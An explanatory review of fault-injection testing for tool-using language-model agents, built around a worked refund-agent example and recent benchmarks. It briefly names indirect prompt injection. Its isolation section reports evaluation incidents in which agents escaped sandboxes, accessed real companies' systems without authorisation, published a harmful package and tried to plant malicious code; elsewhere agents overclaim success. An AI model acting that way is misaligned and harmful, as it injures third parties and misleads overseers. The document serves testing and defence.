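# Testing language-model agents by disturbing their environment: random faults, likely failures and worst cases

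## Background: agents, environments and disturbances

Disturbance testing means changing an AI agent's environment and checking whether the agent still does its job. The agents here are language models, like those behind ChatGPT, that a developer has connected to tools such as a database, a web browser or a payment service. A tester takes control of part of the environment, makes a tool reply late or with wrong data, and looks for the changes that make the agent fail. Engineers have tested aircraft and vehicle software this way for over a decade, but most of the work on language-model agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

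### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine. The agent program puts the user's request into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model then either requests a tool call or writes a message to the user, which ends the loop. If it requests a call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

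An agent's environment is everything it interacts with (tools, stored data, web pages, users, other agents). A disturbance is a change to that environment that the tester makes and the agent does not choose. The model learns about an order database or a bank ledger only through what the tools return, and a wrong reply persists. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, at least until the program condenses a long conversation, so a false account balance from the second call is still there when the model decides on the fifth.

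The simplest place to put a disturbance is between the tool and the prompt. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents under production-like stress, wraps every tool call in an injector that randomly selects a fault or no fault. If it selects no fault, the tool's real reply passes through. If it selects a fault classed as recoverable, it returns an error message without running the tool. For any other fault, it runs the tool and alters the reply. This requires no changes to the model or the tool. User messages, database records and web pages can also carry disturbances, and both testers and attackers can use them. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a page that the agent will read (indirect prompt injection).

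Most of what follows uses two example disturbances: a timeout, where no reply arrives in time, and stale data, where an out-of-date reply arrives and looks fine. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes failures that an agent can read, like the timeout, from failures that it must infer, like the stale data. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) replayed recorded runs of five agents with altered tool replies. A simple retry raised the weakest agent's success rate under timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. With stale data, the same agent succeeded in about 3 or 4 cases out of 10, whichever fix they switched on.

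### The formal description

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, wrote down a set-up for aircraft collision avoidance that carries over to tool-using agents with little change. At each step $t$ the agent $\mathcal{M}$ acts on the observations it has received so far:

$$\mu_{t+1}, a_t = \mathcal{M}(o_{0:t})$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $o_{0:t}$ the observations up to that point and $\mu$ whatever internal state the agent keeps. The environment $\mathcal{E}$ then evolves with the agent's actions and with the disturbances $x$:

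$$z_{t+1}, o_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}(a_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

For a language-model agent, $a_t$ is a tool call, $o_{t+1}$ is the reply, and $z$ is the state of the world behind the tools, such as what the database holds or how much money has left the account. The disturbance changes $z$ or $o$, and the agent sees only $o$.

The disturbance model $p(x \mid s)$ gives the probability of a disturbance $x$ in ordinary use, given the state $s$, which combines $\mu$ and $z$. A tester can build this model from data or expert judgement. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, so the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step.

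A trajectory is the full record of one run, with its disturbances, observations and actions. The observations are included because they show whether an agent ignored a correction or never received one, which are different defects. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of what fault-injection tests can establish, points out that two runs can contain the same injected fault and end in the same outcome, even though a later tool call showed the agent the truth in only one of them.

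*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) simplifies further by holding the agent and the environment fixed. The disturbances alone then determine the run, so $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the whole sequence of disturbances and $\mathbf{s}$ is the resulting states. A failure is any run that violates a stated property $\psi$, written $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$. The survey calls whoever picks the disturbances an "adversary", but "tester" is less confusing for agents, which also have real attackers. The simplification doesn't quite fit language models, because a model samples its output and the same disturbances can lead to different runs. A deterministic example avoids that complication for now.

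### A refund agent, and three questions about it

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. The agent is deterministic and makes five tool calls in a fixed sequence: find the order, read the balance, read the limit, issue the refund and confirm. Each call independently works normally with probability 0.96, times out with probability 0.03 and returns stale data with probability 0.01. All the figures are invented.

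Three patterns of disturbance cause the shop to lose money. If the balance is stale (failure A), the agent overlooks a recent credit and overpays by $50. If the refund call and the confirmation both time out (failure B), the agent reports that the refund failed when it actually went through, and the shop pays the $200 a second time. If the balance, the limit and the confirmation are all stale (failure C), the agent pays far too much under a limit that no longer applies, and the error goes unnoticed until $5,000 is gone because the confirmation returns an old record. Every other combination is harmless. When two patterns coincide, only the larger loss counts.

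| Failure | Disturbed calls | Loss | Probability, all other calls normal | Probability, other calls in any state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 stale | $50 | 0.0085 | 0.01 |
| B | 4 and 5 time out | $200 | 0.00080 | 0.0009 |
| C | 2, 3 and 5 stale | $5,000 | 0.00000092 | 0.000001 |

A tester might want to know how often this agent fails. Corso and colleagues define this as the expected share of failing runs when disturbances arise as they do in ordinary use. With a finite list of possible sequences, as here, it is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that end in failure:

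$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{\mathbf{x} \,:\, f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi} p(\mathbf{x})$$

For the refund agent, it is 0.01 + 0.0009 − 0.000009, or about 0.0109, which is about one run in 92. The subtraction corrects for counting runs with both A and B twice. Failure C adds nothing to the total because every run with C already has a stale balance.

Or the tester might ask which failure is the most likely:

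$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

The answer is the sequence in which call 2 is stale and everything else is normal, which has probability 0.01 × 0.96⁴, or 0.0085. The next most likely sequence, B with the other three calls normal, is about a tenth as likely.

Or the tester might ask which disturbance does the most damage. Write $L$ for the loss and $X_{\text{adm}}$ for the admissible set, the disturbances that the tester may use:

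$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x} \in X_{\text{adm}}} \; L(f(\mathbf{x}))$$

The answer is now C, which loses $5,000. Its trajectory, with calls 1 and 4 normal, has probability 9.2 × 10⁻⁷, or about one run in 1.1 million. The formula doesn't include the disturbance model, so the worst case alone doesn't show how often it occurs. This agent loses about 68 cents per run on average, and C accounts for half a cent of that.

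Corso and colleagues divide the tasks slightly differently. Their survey includes estimating failure probability and finding the most likely failure, but its third task is falsification, the search for any failure at all. Worst-case search is falsification with a stricter objective. Lee and colleagues describe existing falsification algorithms as looking for the failure with the lowest robustness, a number that measures how far a run stays from violating the property and is negative if the run violates it. Their own method does not grade failures by severity. Once the search reaches a failure, it works only on making the path to that failure more probable. On the refund agent, such a search should settle on A, since nothing in its objective would lead it to C instead.

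Likelihood matters because a tester with enough control can nearly always force a failure, and many of the failures found this way are of little use to an engineer. In a driving example from Lee and colleagues, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid that collision. For the refund agent, 99 of the 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of disturbances lose money. A tester who tried each sequence once would report a failure rate of 41%, while the true rate in use is 1.1%.

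The probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure, which Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) count as an advantage in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. This bound applies to each failing trajectory separately, not to their total probability. With hundreds of tool calls and thousands of ways to go wrong, each failing trajectory could be very improbable while the agent still fails every other day. Even with five calls, the total probability of failure (0.0109) is higher than that of the most likely failing trajectory (0.0085). Longer runs are also more likely to meet a disturbance. Under these probabilities, a five-call run meets at least one 18% of the time, and a twenty-call run 56% of the time.

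All of these answers depend on what the tester assumed beforehand. The worst case depends on the admissible set. If the tester allows at most two disturbances per run, C is excluded and the worst case is B, at $200. If only one is allowed, the worst case is A, at $50.

The other two answers depend on the disturbance model, which makes the doubtful assumption that faults are independent. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a fault profile from bug reports and other discussion threads in 1,774 public repositories of tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents over a shared protocol. In that profile, 91.3% of failures are permanent, meaning that they recur on every call until somebody fixes the cause, and under 1% are transient. They caution that public bug reports over-represent persistent faults, and the profile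 does not give operational failure rates. Still, suppose that calls 4 and 5 go to the same payment server, and that an outage which hits call 4 always lasts through call 5. The probability of B then rises from 0.0009 to 0.03, even though the agent is the same. B also overtakes A as the most likely failure, because the probability that B occurs and the other calls are normal is now 0.027.

### Where the methods come from

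The oldest strand is software fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce errors and watch how a system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, gives the usual reason for doing this, which is that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for on a live system. Engineers later applied the method to web services. A tool called Gremlin perturbed the messages between the small services within a large application, and chaos engineering went further by injecting controlled faults into systems in production. Current agent studies openly build on this work. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), which injects faults into agents' tool actions, cites Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira's 2016 survey of software fault injection and the work of Basiri and colleagues on chaos engineering.

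Directed search for failures comes from control engineering. Donzé and Maler's work on robustness (2010) let testers search for failures by minimising a number with an optimiser, instead of drawing scenarios at random. The tool S-TaLiRo followed in 2011. Lee and colleagues added the disturbance model and applied the resulting method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers had taken up adversarial testing, best known for small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues extended this approach to catastrophic failures of learned agents. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists their work among methods for estimating the probability of rare failures.

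### What a search for failures can prove

A search can prove that a failure exists by finding one run in which, for example, the agent overpays, though this proves it only for the simulated shop in which it happened. This works for what Corso and colleagues call safety properties, which require that some bad event never occurs. It does not work for a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "the customer gets an answer", because the answer could still come after the run ends. In practice, testers set a deadline and count missing it as a bad event.

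Formal verification tries to prove that a system has no failures. It builds a mathematical model of the system and proves or exhaustively checks that a property holds. Falsification scales to much larger systems but, as Lee and colleagues put it, "generally cannot prove the absence of failures". The refund example is an exception because it has only 243 sequences, so anyone can check them all and be certain that the other 144 are harmless. If the tester can freely rewrite the text of a tool reply, there are too many sequences to check. No one can write down a usable model of the agent either, because the techniques that verify small neural networks do not scale to networks with billions of parameters. Even where a proof exists, it covers only the model of the tools, and the real payment server may behave in ways that the model leaves out.

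Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how confident a tester can be when a search finds no failures. Random runs support a statistical claim, though often a weak one. A hundred random runs of the refund agent have about a one in three chance of showing no failure, and a hundred thousand would still miss C nine times out of ten. A directed search can find C much sooner because it ignores how improbable C is. But if it finds nothing, the tester can't estimate a failure rate from its runs, because the search chose them instead of drawing them from the disturbance model.

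## Setting up a test: what the tester controls and what counts as failure

In the refund example, the disturbances, probabilities and losses were given. For a real agent, the tester has to choose or measure them, and a poor choice can hide a real failure or produce a false one.

### Channels

A channel is a place where a disturbance can enter. The table lists the main channels, each with an example for the refund agent and a possible cause in ordinary use.

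| Channel | Example | Possible cause in use |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | The customer gives the wrong order number and corrects it later | People misremember, rephrase and change their minds |
| Tool replies | The balance is a day old | A cache that nobody refreshed |
| Tool availability and timing | The refund call times out | An overloaded server or an expired password |
| Stored records and memory | A saved note wrongly lists the refund as approved | An earlier run that stopped halfway, or a clerk's error |
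| Interface layout | The refund button moves, or a field gets a new name | A redesign or software update |
| Other agents | A warehouse agent reports a return that never arrived | A fault in that agent, or a message about another order |

Attackers can use some of these channels too, but a tester who cares about ordinary use should be able to name an ordinary cause for each disturbance. Without one, nobody can estimate how likely the disturbance is.

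Most published tests cover only one or two channels in detail. For user messages, *ReliabilityBench* points out that people paraphrase, add irrelevant context and correct themselves halfway through a task. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) introduces seven kinds of error, such as a missing step or the wrong tool, into a good step-by-step plan before giving the plan to the agent. For tool replies, *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce agents, changes a single value but keeps the reply correctly formatted and plausible. *DuMateBench* (2026) slows or cuts the agent's network connection and makes tools temporarily unavailable. For stored history, *Recovery-Bench* starts agents from the environment and action history left by an earlier failed run.

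Some disturbances occur without the tester causing them. *MiroFlow* (2026), a framework for research agents, lists search results that vary at random and connections that become unstable during large experiments. These add noise to any test that uses live services, so a tester should at least log them.

A tester who makes a call time out has to decide whether the call took effect. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assume that it did not. Their six visible errors, including timeouts, stop the tool from running, while their three silent corruptions let it run and alter only the reply. Retrying after a timeout is therefore always safe in their tests, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A test built on this assumption would never find the refund agent's failure B, in which the call takes effect but the reply is lost.

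### Limits on the disturbances

The admissible set usually limits the number of disturbances, their size and their timing. For the refund agent, the table sets the worst case under each limit on number beside the share of ordinary runs that the limit covers:

| Limit per run | Sequences within the limit | Share of ordinary runs within the limit | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 disturbance | 11 | 98.5% | A, $50 |
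| 2 disturbances | 51 | 99.94% | B, $200 |
| 3 disturbances | 131 | 99.999% | C, $5,000 |

A limit of two covers all but 6 ordinary runs in 10,000, yet it excludes the most expensive failure.

Chen and colleagues allow at most five random faults per run, and at most two in a row on the same tool. Each call has a 40% chance of a fault until the run reaches a limit, so the fifth fault comes after about 13 calls on average, and no random faults occur after that. In a long task, the important calls could easily go undisturbed, since actions like issuing a refund tend to come near the end.

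Limits on repeated faults can also exclude ordinary events. Suppose calls 4 and 5 both go to the payment server and the tester forbids two faults in a row there. This rules out B, but it also rules out any outage that lasts more than one call. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by treating lasting outages separately. They can block a tool for the whole run without counting it towards the five random faults.

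Their factual errors change a value by 10 to 25%. A larger change can make the test easier, because an agent is more likely to notice a balance that is wrong by a factor of ten. *DuMateBench* has one schedule with faults at start-up and another with faults that recur during the run. The benchmark sets each fault's type, schedule, duration, probability and random seed (a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable), which is roughly what another tester would need to reproduce the fault.

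### Keeping the task solvable

The task has to remain solvable, meaning that a competent agent could still complete it or safely decline. If the tester blocks every tool that can issue a refund, no agent can issue one, and the tester learns nothing about the agent by counting these runs as failures.

When faults are purely random, an agent's result depends partly on whether the fault happens to clear, so an agent that retries blindly can look better than a sensible one. Chen and colleagues therefore fix in advance what a good agent should do. In one scenario, the original tool still works and the agent can retry. In another, the tester blocks that tool for the whole run and the agent must switch to an equivalent one. In the last, nothing works and the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person.

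Solvability is harder to judge for silent errors. In failure A, an agent could notice the stale balance only if something else revealed it, such as a timestamp or a second tool that lists recent credits. If nothing does, the shop still loses $50, but even a better agent would not have avoided the loss, so the tester has found a fault in the tools.

Testers can check that a task is solvable by having something solve it. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a disturbed task only if it has a recovery that a program can verify. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) has a language model attempt each new subtask ten times and accepts the subtask if at least three attempts succeed. It also forbids requirements that no documentation or error message reveals. Such requirements cause a careful agent to be marked wrong for correctly reporting that it is blocked, while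 a reckless agent sometimes guesses right.

Even if every part of a task passes this check, the whole task may be unfair. Wan and colleagues join their subtasks into chains of up to 20 but did not have a model solve the assembled chains. When they later tested 19 models, every model failed all its attempts at 18 of the 226 chains. A reference solution passes each of these 18, so they are solvable. The models might have failed because the chains are hard or because the instructions omit something that the checker requires.

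The scoring needs a separate category for safely declining a task. Chen and colleagues build on benchmarks that give no credit for correctly stopping, so they use impossible tasks in training but not in evaluation. Wan and colleagues let the agent report that it is blocked. They record these runs separately but still don't count them as passes.

### Where the probabilities come from

The best source for a disturbance model is usually a log of the agent's own tool calls. If 30 out of 1,000 logged calls timed out, 0.03 is a reasonable estimate of the timeout probability, and the log also shows whether timeouts cluster.

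Logs are much less useful for silent errors, because a stale reply looks like any other reply. *RITE* takes its test inputs from the logs of workflows that a company already runs, but it takes its silent errors from the error categories of earlier studies, and two authors judged which ones fit. A tester who needs to know how often silent errors occur could sample past replies and compare each one with what the source database held at the time.

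A tester who has no logs from real use can run agents and record what goes wrong. Dong and colleagues did this to get realistic faults for training. They ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool replies, of which 24,510 (13.8%) were errors. They sorted the errors into eight families with the help of a language model. Unavailable servers made up 33.6% of the errors, login and permission problems 17.9%, timeouts 14.7% and dropped network connections only 0.3%.

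These figures are not yet a disturbance model. Some of the errors, such as an invalid argument, can be the agent's own mistake rather than the environment's doing, and the families cover only visible errors. When Dong and colleagues inject faults, they disturb 20% of replies and choose the eight families equally often, so that agents in training encounter enough of the rare ones. Dropped connections then make up about an eighth of the injected faults, roughly forty times their observed share. This is sensible for training, but a tester who wants a failure rate should keep the observed shares.

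The remaining option is an error model with a few adjustable numbers. The simplest is in *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), which rejects each tool call with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Ao and colleagues give their 30 simulated tools a base success rate of 0.8 and five kinds of error (invalid input, failed operation, timeout, calculation error and overflow), and they allow the agent ten turns to finish. According to a third-party summary of *ResiliBench*, a call's chance of success also depends on which other tools it needs and on the earlier calls.

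How long a fault lasts can matter more than how often it occurs. Suppose failures at the 0.8 success rate were independent and each turn held one call. An agent that just retried after every failure would complete a five-call task within ten turns more than 99% of the time. But under the mostly permanent faults in Iannillo and colleagues' profile, retrying would rarely help. The same agents can therefore rank differently under two error models that have the same failure rate per call.

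Many published fault rates are deliberately high. Chen and colleagues call their 40% chance of a fault per call an intentionally severe stress test, and they also ran milder versions with a chance as low as 5%. At 40%, only 8% of five-call runs would have no fault, compared with 82% for the refund agent. High rates let testers compare agents without waiting for rare faults, but the resulting failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

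### Checking for failure

The simplest check compares the final state with the correct one. For the refund agent, the ledger should show one refund of the right amount. This catches A, B and C, but it would miss a payment to the wrong customer that the agent later reversed. To catch that, the tester can write rules the agent must never break, such as "never pay anyone but the customer who placed the order", and have a program check them after every call.

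An agent can also leave the ledger correct but give the customer a wrong answer. Wan and colleagues check the state and the answer separately. Excluding the chains that no model passed, 77% of the failing runs reached the correct final state and failed only on the final answer, so a state check alone would have counted them as successes.

Testers often use another language model to judge requirements that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether the agent explains a refusal accurately. Wan and colleagues note that such judges are known to favour longer answers and their own output, so the judge in their test can change a pass to a fail but not a fail to a pass, and its verdicts don't affect the published scores. Dong and colleagues, who doubt that fixed rules can reliably assess long runs, combine a model's judgement with a program's and discard the runs on which the two disagree. Discarding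 these runs gives them cleaner training data, but it would bias an estimate of the failure rate, because the runs that are hard to judge are unlikely to be a random sample.

A pass-or-fail check also gives a search no guidance until it reaches a failure. In a pedestrian-crossing example from Koren and colleagues, the search also receives the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. It learns early to move them closer together, and it finds collisions sooner. For the refund agent, the money lost is a poor measure of how close a run came to failure. A timeout on the refund call alone loses no money, so this run scores the same as an undisturbed one even though it is halfway to B. A better score would count a run as closer to failure whenever the ledger shows a payment that the agent hasn't confirmed.

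Ao and colleagues grade outcomes as full success, partial success or failure. These grades measure how much of the task the agent completed, not how close it came to doing harm.

A faulty checker creates false failures. Wan and colleagues describe a text comparison that rejects "48,210" because the reference answer is "48210". If the refund agent writes amounts with a comma and handles an order of that size, the checker marks the run as a failure even when all five calls work normally. This undisturbed run has probability 0.96⁵, or 0.82, which makes it far more likely than any real failure. A search for the most likely failure would therefore return it, and the tester would learn only that the checker is broken.

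Less obvious checker errors can do more damage because the tester may not notice them. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of good runs at random, the refund agent's measured failure rate rises from 1.1% to 3.1%, and nearly two-thirds of the reported failures are false. The checker therefore has to be more accurate when real failures are rarer.

Testers can try out the checker before they run any agent. Wan and colleagues require that it fail a run in which the agent does nothing, pass the reference solution, and fail a copy of the solution in which they have corrupted the evidence for each check. A reviewer then looked for correct solutions that the finished checker rejected or wrong answers that it accepted, and still found six faults, all of them programming mistakes rather than design flaws. In a disturbance test, the checker also needs its own access to the true state. If it reads the balance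 through the disturbed tool, it compares one stale number with another and passes the run.

### Environments, reset and replay

An emulated environment takes the least work to set up. A second language model reads the tool's description and makes up a plausible reply. Dong and colleagues warn that these replies can be wrong and that the simulated state can drift over a long run. For example, an emulated ledger might lose the record of a payment, and the tester would then blame the agent for a double refund.

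An executable sandbox runs real code on a real database, so a payment stays in the ledger until something removes it. Dong and colleagues built 557 such sandboxes from the descriptions of widely used tool servers. A replica copies a system already in use. *RITE* runs copies of deployed shop workflows with the side effects removed. Replicas are closer to the real system than sandboxes are, but without real traffic they may not reproduce delays that appear only under heavy load.

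A search compares many runs, so every run has to start from the same state. Koren and colleagues require the simulator to provide three functions. One resets it to a given starting state, another advances it by one step under a chosen disturbance and returns the probability of that step and whether a failure occurred, and the third reports whether the run is over. For the refund agent, a reset means restoring the ledger, the agent's memory and the clock. Otherwise a refund left over from run 39 could cause a double payment in run 40, and the tester would blame the wrong disturbance.

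Replay lets a tester repeat a failing run with one thing changed, for example B without its second timeout. Dong and colleagues save the environment's state just before the first wrong step and restart from there. For the aircraft simulator, Koren and colleagues let the search choose only the random seeds, and reusing the same seeds should reproduce the same encounter.

Fixing the environment's seed doesn't make the agent's behavior repeatable, because the language model still samples its output. Wan and colleagues ran every task five times with sampling on. Their 19 models scored within 7 points of each other when a task counted as passed if any of the five attempts succeeded, but the scores spread over 44 points when all five had to succeed. Turning sampling off helps, but it doesn't guarantee identical output from a model that a company hosts. The results of the model's calculations can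 depend on which other requests the server is processing, and the company may update or withdraw the model.

The tester can record the model's outputs and replay them to reproduce a failure exactly and inspect it. But if the tester changes the disturbance, the recording no longer shows what the agent would do, so the tester has to run the model again. The model's outputs can vary between runs, so each disturbance has a probability of causing failure, which a single run can't estimate well. If a disturbance makes the agent fail 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five runs will include no failures.

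It also helps to attach a disturbance to an event, such as "the first refund call", rather than to a call number. If the agent reads the balance twice, every later call's number goes up by one, and a timeout set for call 4 hits the limit check instead of the refund.

### Isolation

An agent that finds a tool blocked may look for another way to do its task, and may leave the test environment in the process. Several organisations disclosed such cases in July and August 2026. All were in cyber-security evaluations, where the agent's task is to break into a simulated system, but the set-up problems also apply to disturbance tests.

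On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for machine-learning models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment.

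In four of the six runs, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company online with the same name. In another run, the model published a harmful software package that then ran on 15 real systems. The models mostly assumed that what they found was part of the exercise. The oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

OpenAI reported a similar case with Irregular. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same issue in one evaluation scenario, according to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an October 2026 commentary in SC Media.

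The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a cyber-security evaluation 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents did not break out of the sandbox, as Scientific American also reported.

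These cases do not show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and 17 of the 19 actions came from one model. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, said on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the trouble began when the model couldn't reach its intended target. This is a concern for disturbance testing because a tester who injects timeouts creates the same situation on purpose. AISI found that some of its prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. It suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents did so even with correct instructions. Checking that a task is solvable is therefore partly a safety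 measure, and AISI is adding such checks.

Before the first run, the tester should try to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox, since neither the prompt nor a supplier's assurance proves what the network allows. An agent that uses a hosted model needs a connection to that model. *DuMateBench* routes this traffic separately from the agent's own, and a tester could use the same separation to block everything else. Payment keys and email accounts should be dummies, and the names of fictional companies shouldn't match real web addresses. The instructions should also state which systems the agent may access. Anthropic thinks such an instruction alone would probably have kept its models off the internet.

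Internet access can also make the reset incomplete. One of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. Restoring the sandbox wouldn't have removed them, so the later runs were not independent of the earlier ones.

The failure check should count any action outside the permitted systems as a failure, even if the agent completes its task. A check of the final answer alone would score a successful attack on a real company as a pass. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block such actions during the run, because it discovered the incident only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The tester should also save the exact configuration of every run, so that if they later find a mistake in the set-up, they can tell which results it affects.

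## Injecting preset and random faults

The simplest disturbance test runs the same tasks with and without faults and compares the results. The faults come either from a fixed list, such as "time out the refund call", or from a random draw at each call. Most published tests of language-model agents work this way, because the tester needs only an injector, a checker and enough runs.

### Paired runs

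Some tasks are much harder than others, so the tester should compare each disturbed run with a clean run of the same task. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks in the clean environment and 60 of 100 with faults. If the two conditions used different tasks, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be 6.7 points, and a drop of 10 points could easily be luck. With the same tasks in both conditions, only the tasks whose result changes add to the error. Write $b$ for the number of tasks that pass clean and fail disturbed, $c$ for the number that do the reverse, and $n$ for the number of tasks:

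$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 12 tasks change from pass to fail and 2 from fail to pass, the drop is still 10 points, but the standard error is only 3.6.

Some of the 12 may be chance failures that the fault did not cause. Suppose an agent passes a task 80% of the time, with or without the fault. It will pass the clean run and fail the disturbed one in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2), and a tester who counts only $b$ will blame the fault for all of them. The reverse also happens in 16% of pairs, so subtracting $c$ removes the bias. Repeating each condition several times reduces the remaining noise.

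The injector itself could slow or confuse an agent, so Iannillo and colleagues ran every task under three conditions: no injector, an injector that passed every reply through unchanged, and an injector that added faults. The pass-through injector made no detectable difference, which let them attribute the losses in the faulted runs to the faults.

Success rates don't show how much extra work an agent does to recover from a fault. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) used by one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when disturbed, but the median barely changed because a few very long runs caused the increase. A tester who reports only the success rate and the median token count would miss this increase.

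### Levels of disturbance

*ReliabilityBench* puts disturbances on two scales. Its perturbation level $\varepsilon$ covers only the wording of the user's request:

$$\varepsilon = \sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{rewrite } i \text{ applied}]$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of a rewrite. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the request has synonyms, different date formats and a new order of constraints. At 0.2, it also has irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. None of these rewrites should change the correct final state, so the same checker works for every version.

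The fault intensity $\lambda$ sets how often tool calls go wrong, but it isn't the exact probability of a fault. At $\lambda = 0.2$, 17.5% of calls get a fault. Half of these faults are timeouts or rate limits, in which a server refuses a call because it has received too many. The rest are truncated replies, changed data formats and stale data. The benchmark defines reliability as the average probability that an agent passes a task in all $k$ runs, at a given $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$. An agent that passes each run independently with probability 0.9 scores 0.81 at $k = 2$.

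The experiment used 20 tasks, two models that are now old (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), two agent programs and two runs per setting, for 1,280 runs in all. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

The results for faults are harder to trust. The paper reports drops of 7.5 points for one agent program and 10.0 for the other, exactly the same drops it reports for rewording. In a separate experiment with the same intensity of mixed faults, the agents still passed 96.3% of runs, so the real effect may be much smaller. Rate limits ranked as the most damaging fault in that experiment, because agents passed 93.8% of runs with rate limits alone. Each of these percentages comes from 80 runs, so they differ by two runs.

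### Which faults do the most harm

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. Each task ran once without disturbances and also under six disturbances. Tasks have checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, and an agent's score is the share it passes.

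| Setting | What changes | Average score | Average steps, models | Average steps, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54.3% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Page-structure noise | The page's code contains hidden, decoy or broken-up elements | 49.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries fail with probability 0.35 | 46.1% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Visual changes | Text changes size, and elements rotate or move | 45.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
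| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Remapped controls, with notice | Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Remapped controls, no notice | The same, but a single click only selects the button | 26.2% | 91 | 7.7 |

The human testers, who were computer science graduate students, passed every checkpoint in every setting, so the disturbed tasks were solvable.

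Remapping probably did the most harm because repeating an action doesn't help. When clicks fail at random, a second click works 65% of the time, but single clicks never work on a button that needs a double click. Under remapping, 96% of runs contained consecutive identical actions, compared with 58% of clean runs, and one agent repeated the same action 92 times. Part of the drop may also reflect the limit of 100 steps per run, since the models averaged 91 steps and many must have come close to it. The agents were also bad at noticing that they had failed, and in the worst setting they claimed 5.3 successes for every real one.

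Xu and colleagues separately varied where a disturbance enters and what it does. They disturbed four targets: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of the tools. (An earlier benchmark, AgentNoiseBench, covers only user messages and tool results.) In each target, they removed information, added irrelevant information or substituted false information, which gives 12 combinations. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once without a disturbance and once under each combination. If the agent needed the removed information, it could ask a simulated user for it.

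The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which tests the use of many software tools. Disturbed procedures lowered scores the most on APEX-Agents, and information missing from the user's request lowered them the most on Toolathlon.

Their main finding is that which tasks suffer depends more on where information is disturbed than on how. They measured how much each combination lowered the score for 75 pairs of model and task, then correlated these losses. Two disturbances of the same target, such as a missing procedure and a false one, tended to hurt the same tasks. This was less true of two disturbances of the same type in different targets, such as a false procedure and a false tool description. If this holds for other agents, a tester who can run only a few tests should cover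 all the targets before trying every type of corruption in one of them.

Each result comes from a single run, and all 12 disturbed runs of a task are compared with the same clean run. A lucky clean run would therefore make all 12 disturbances look harmful.

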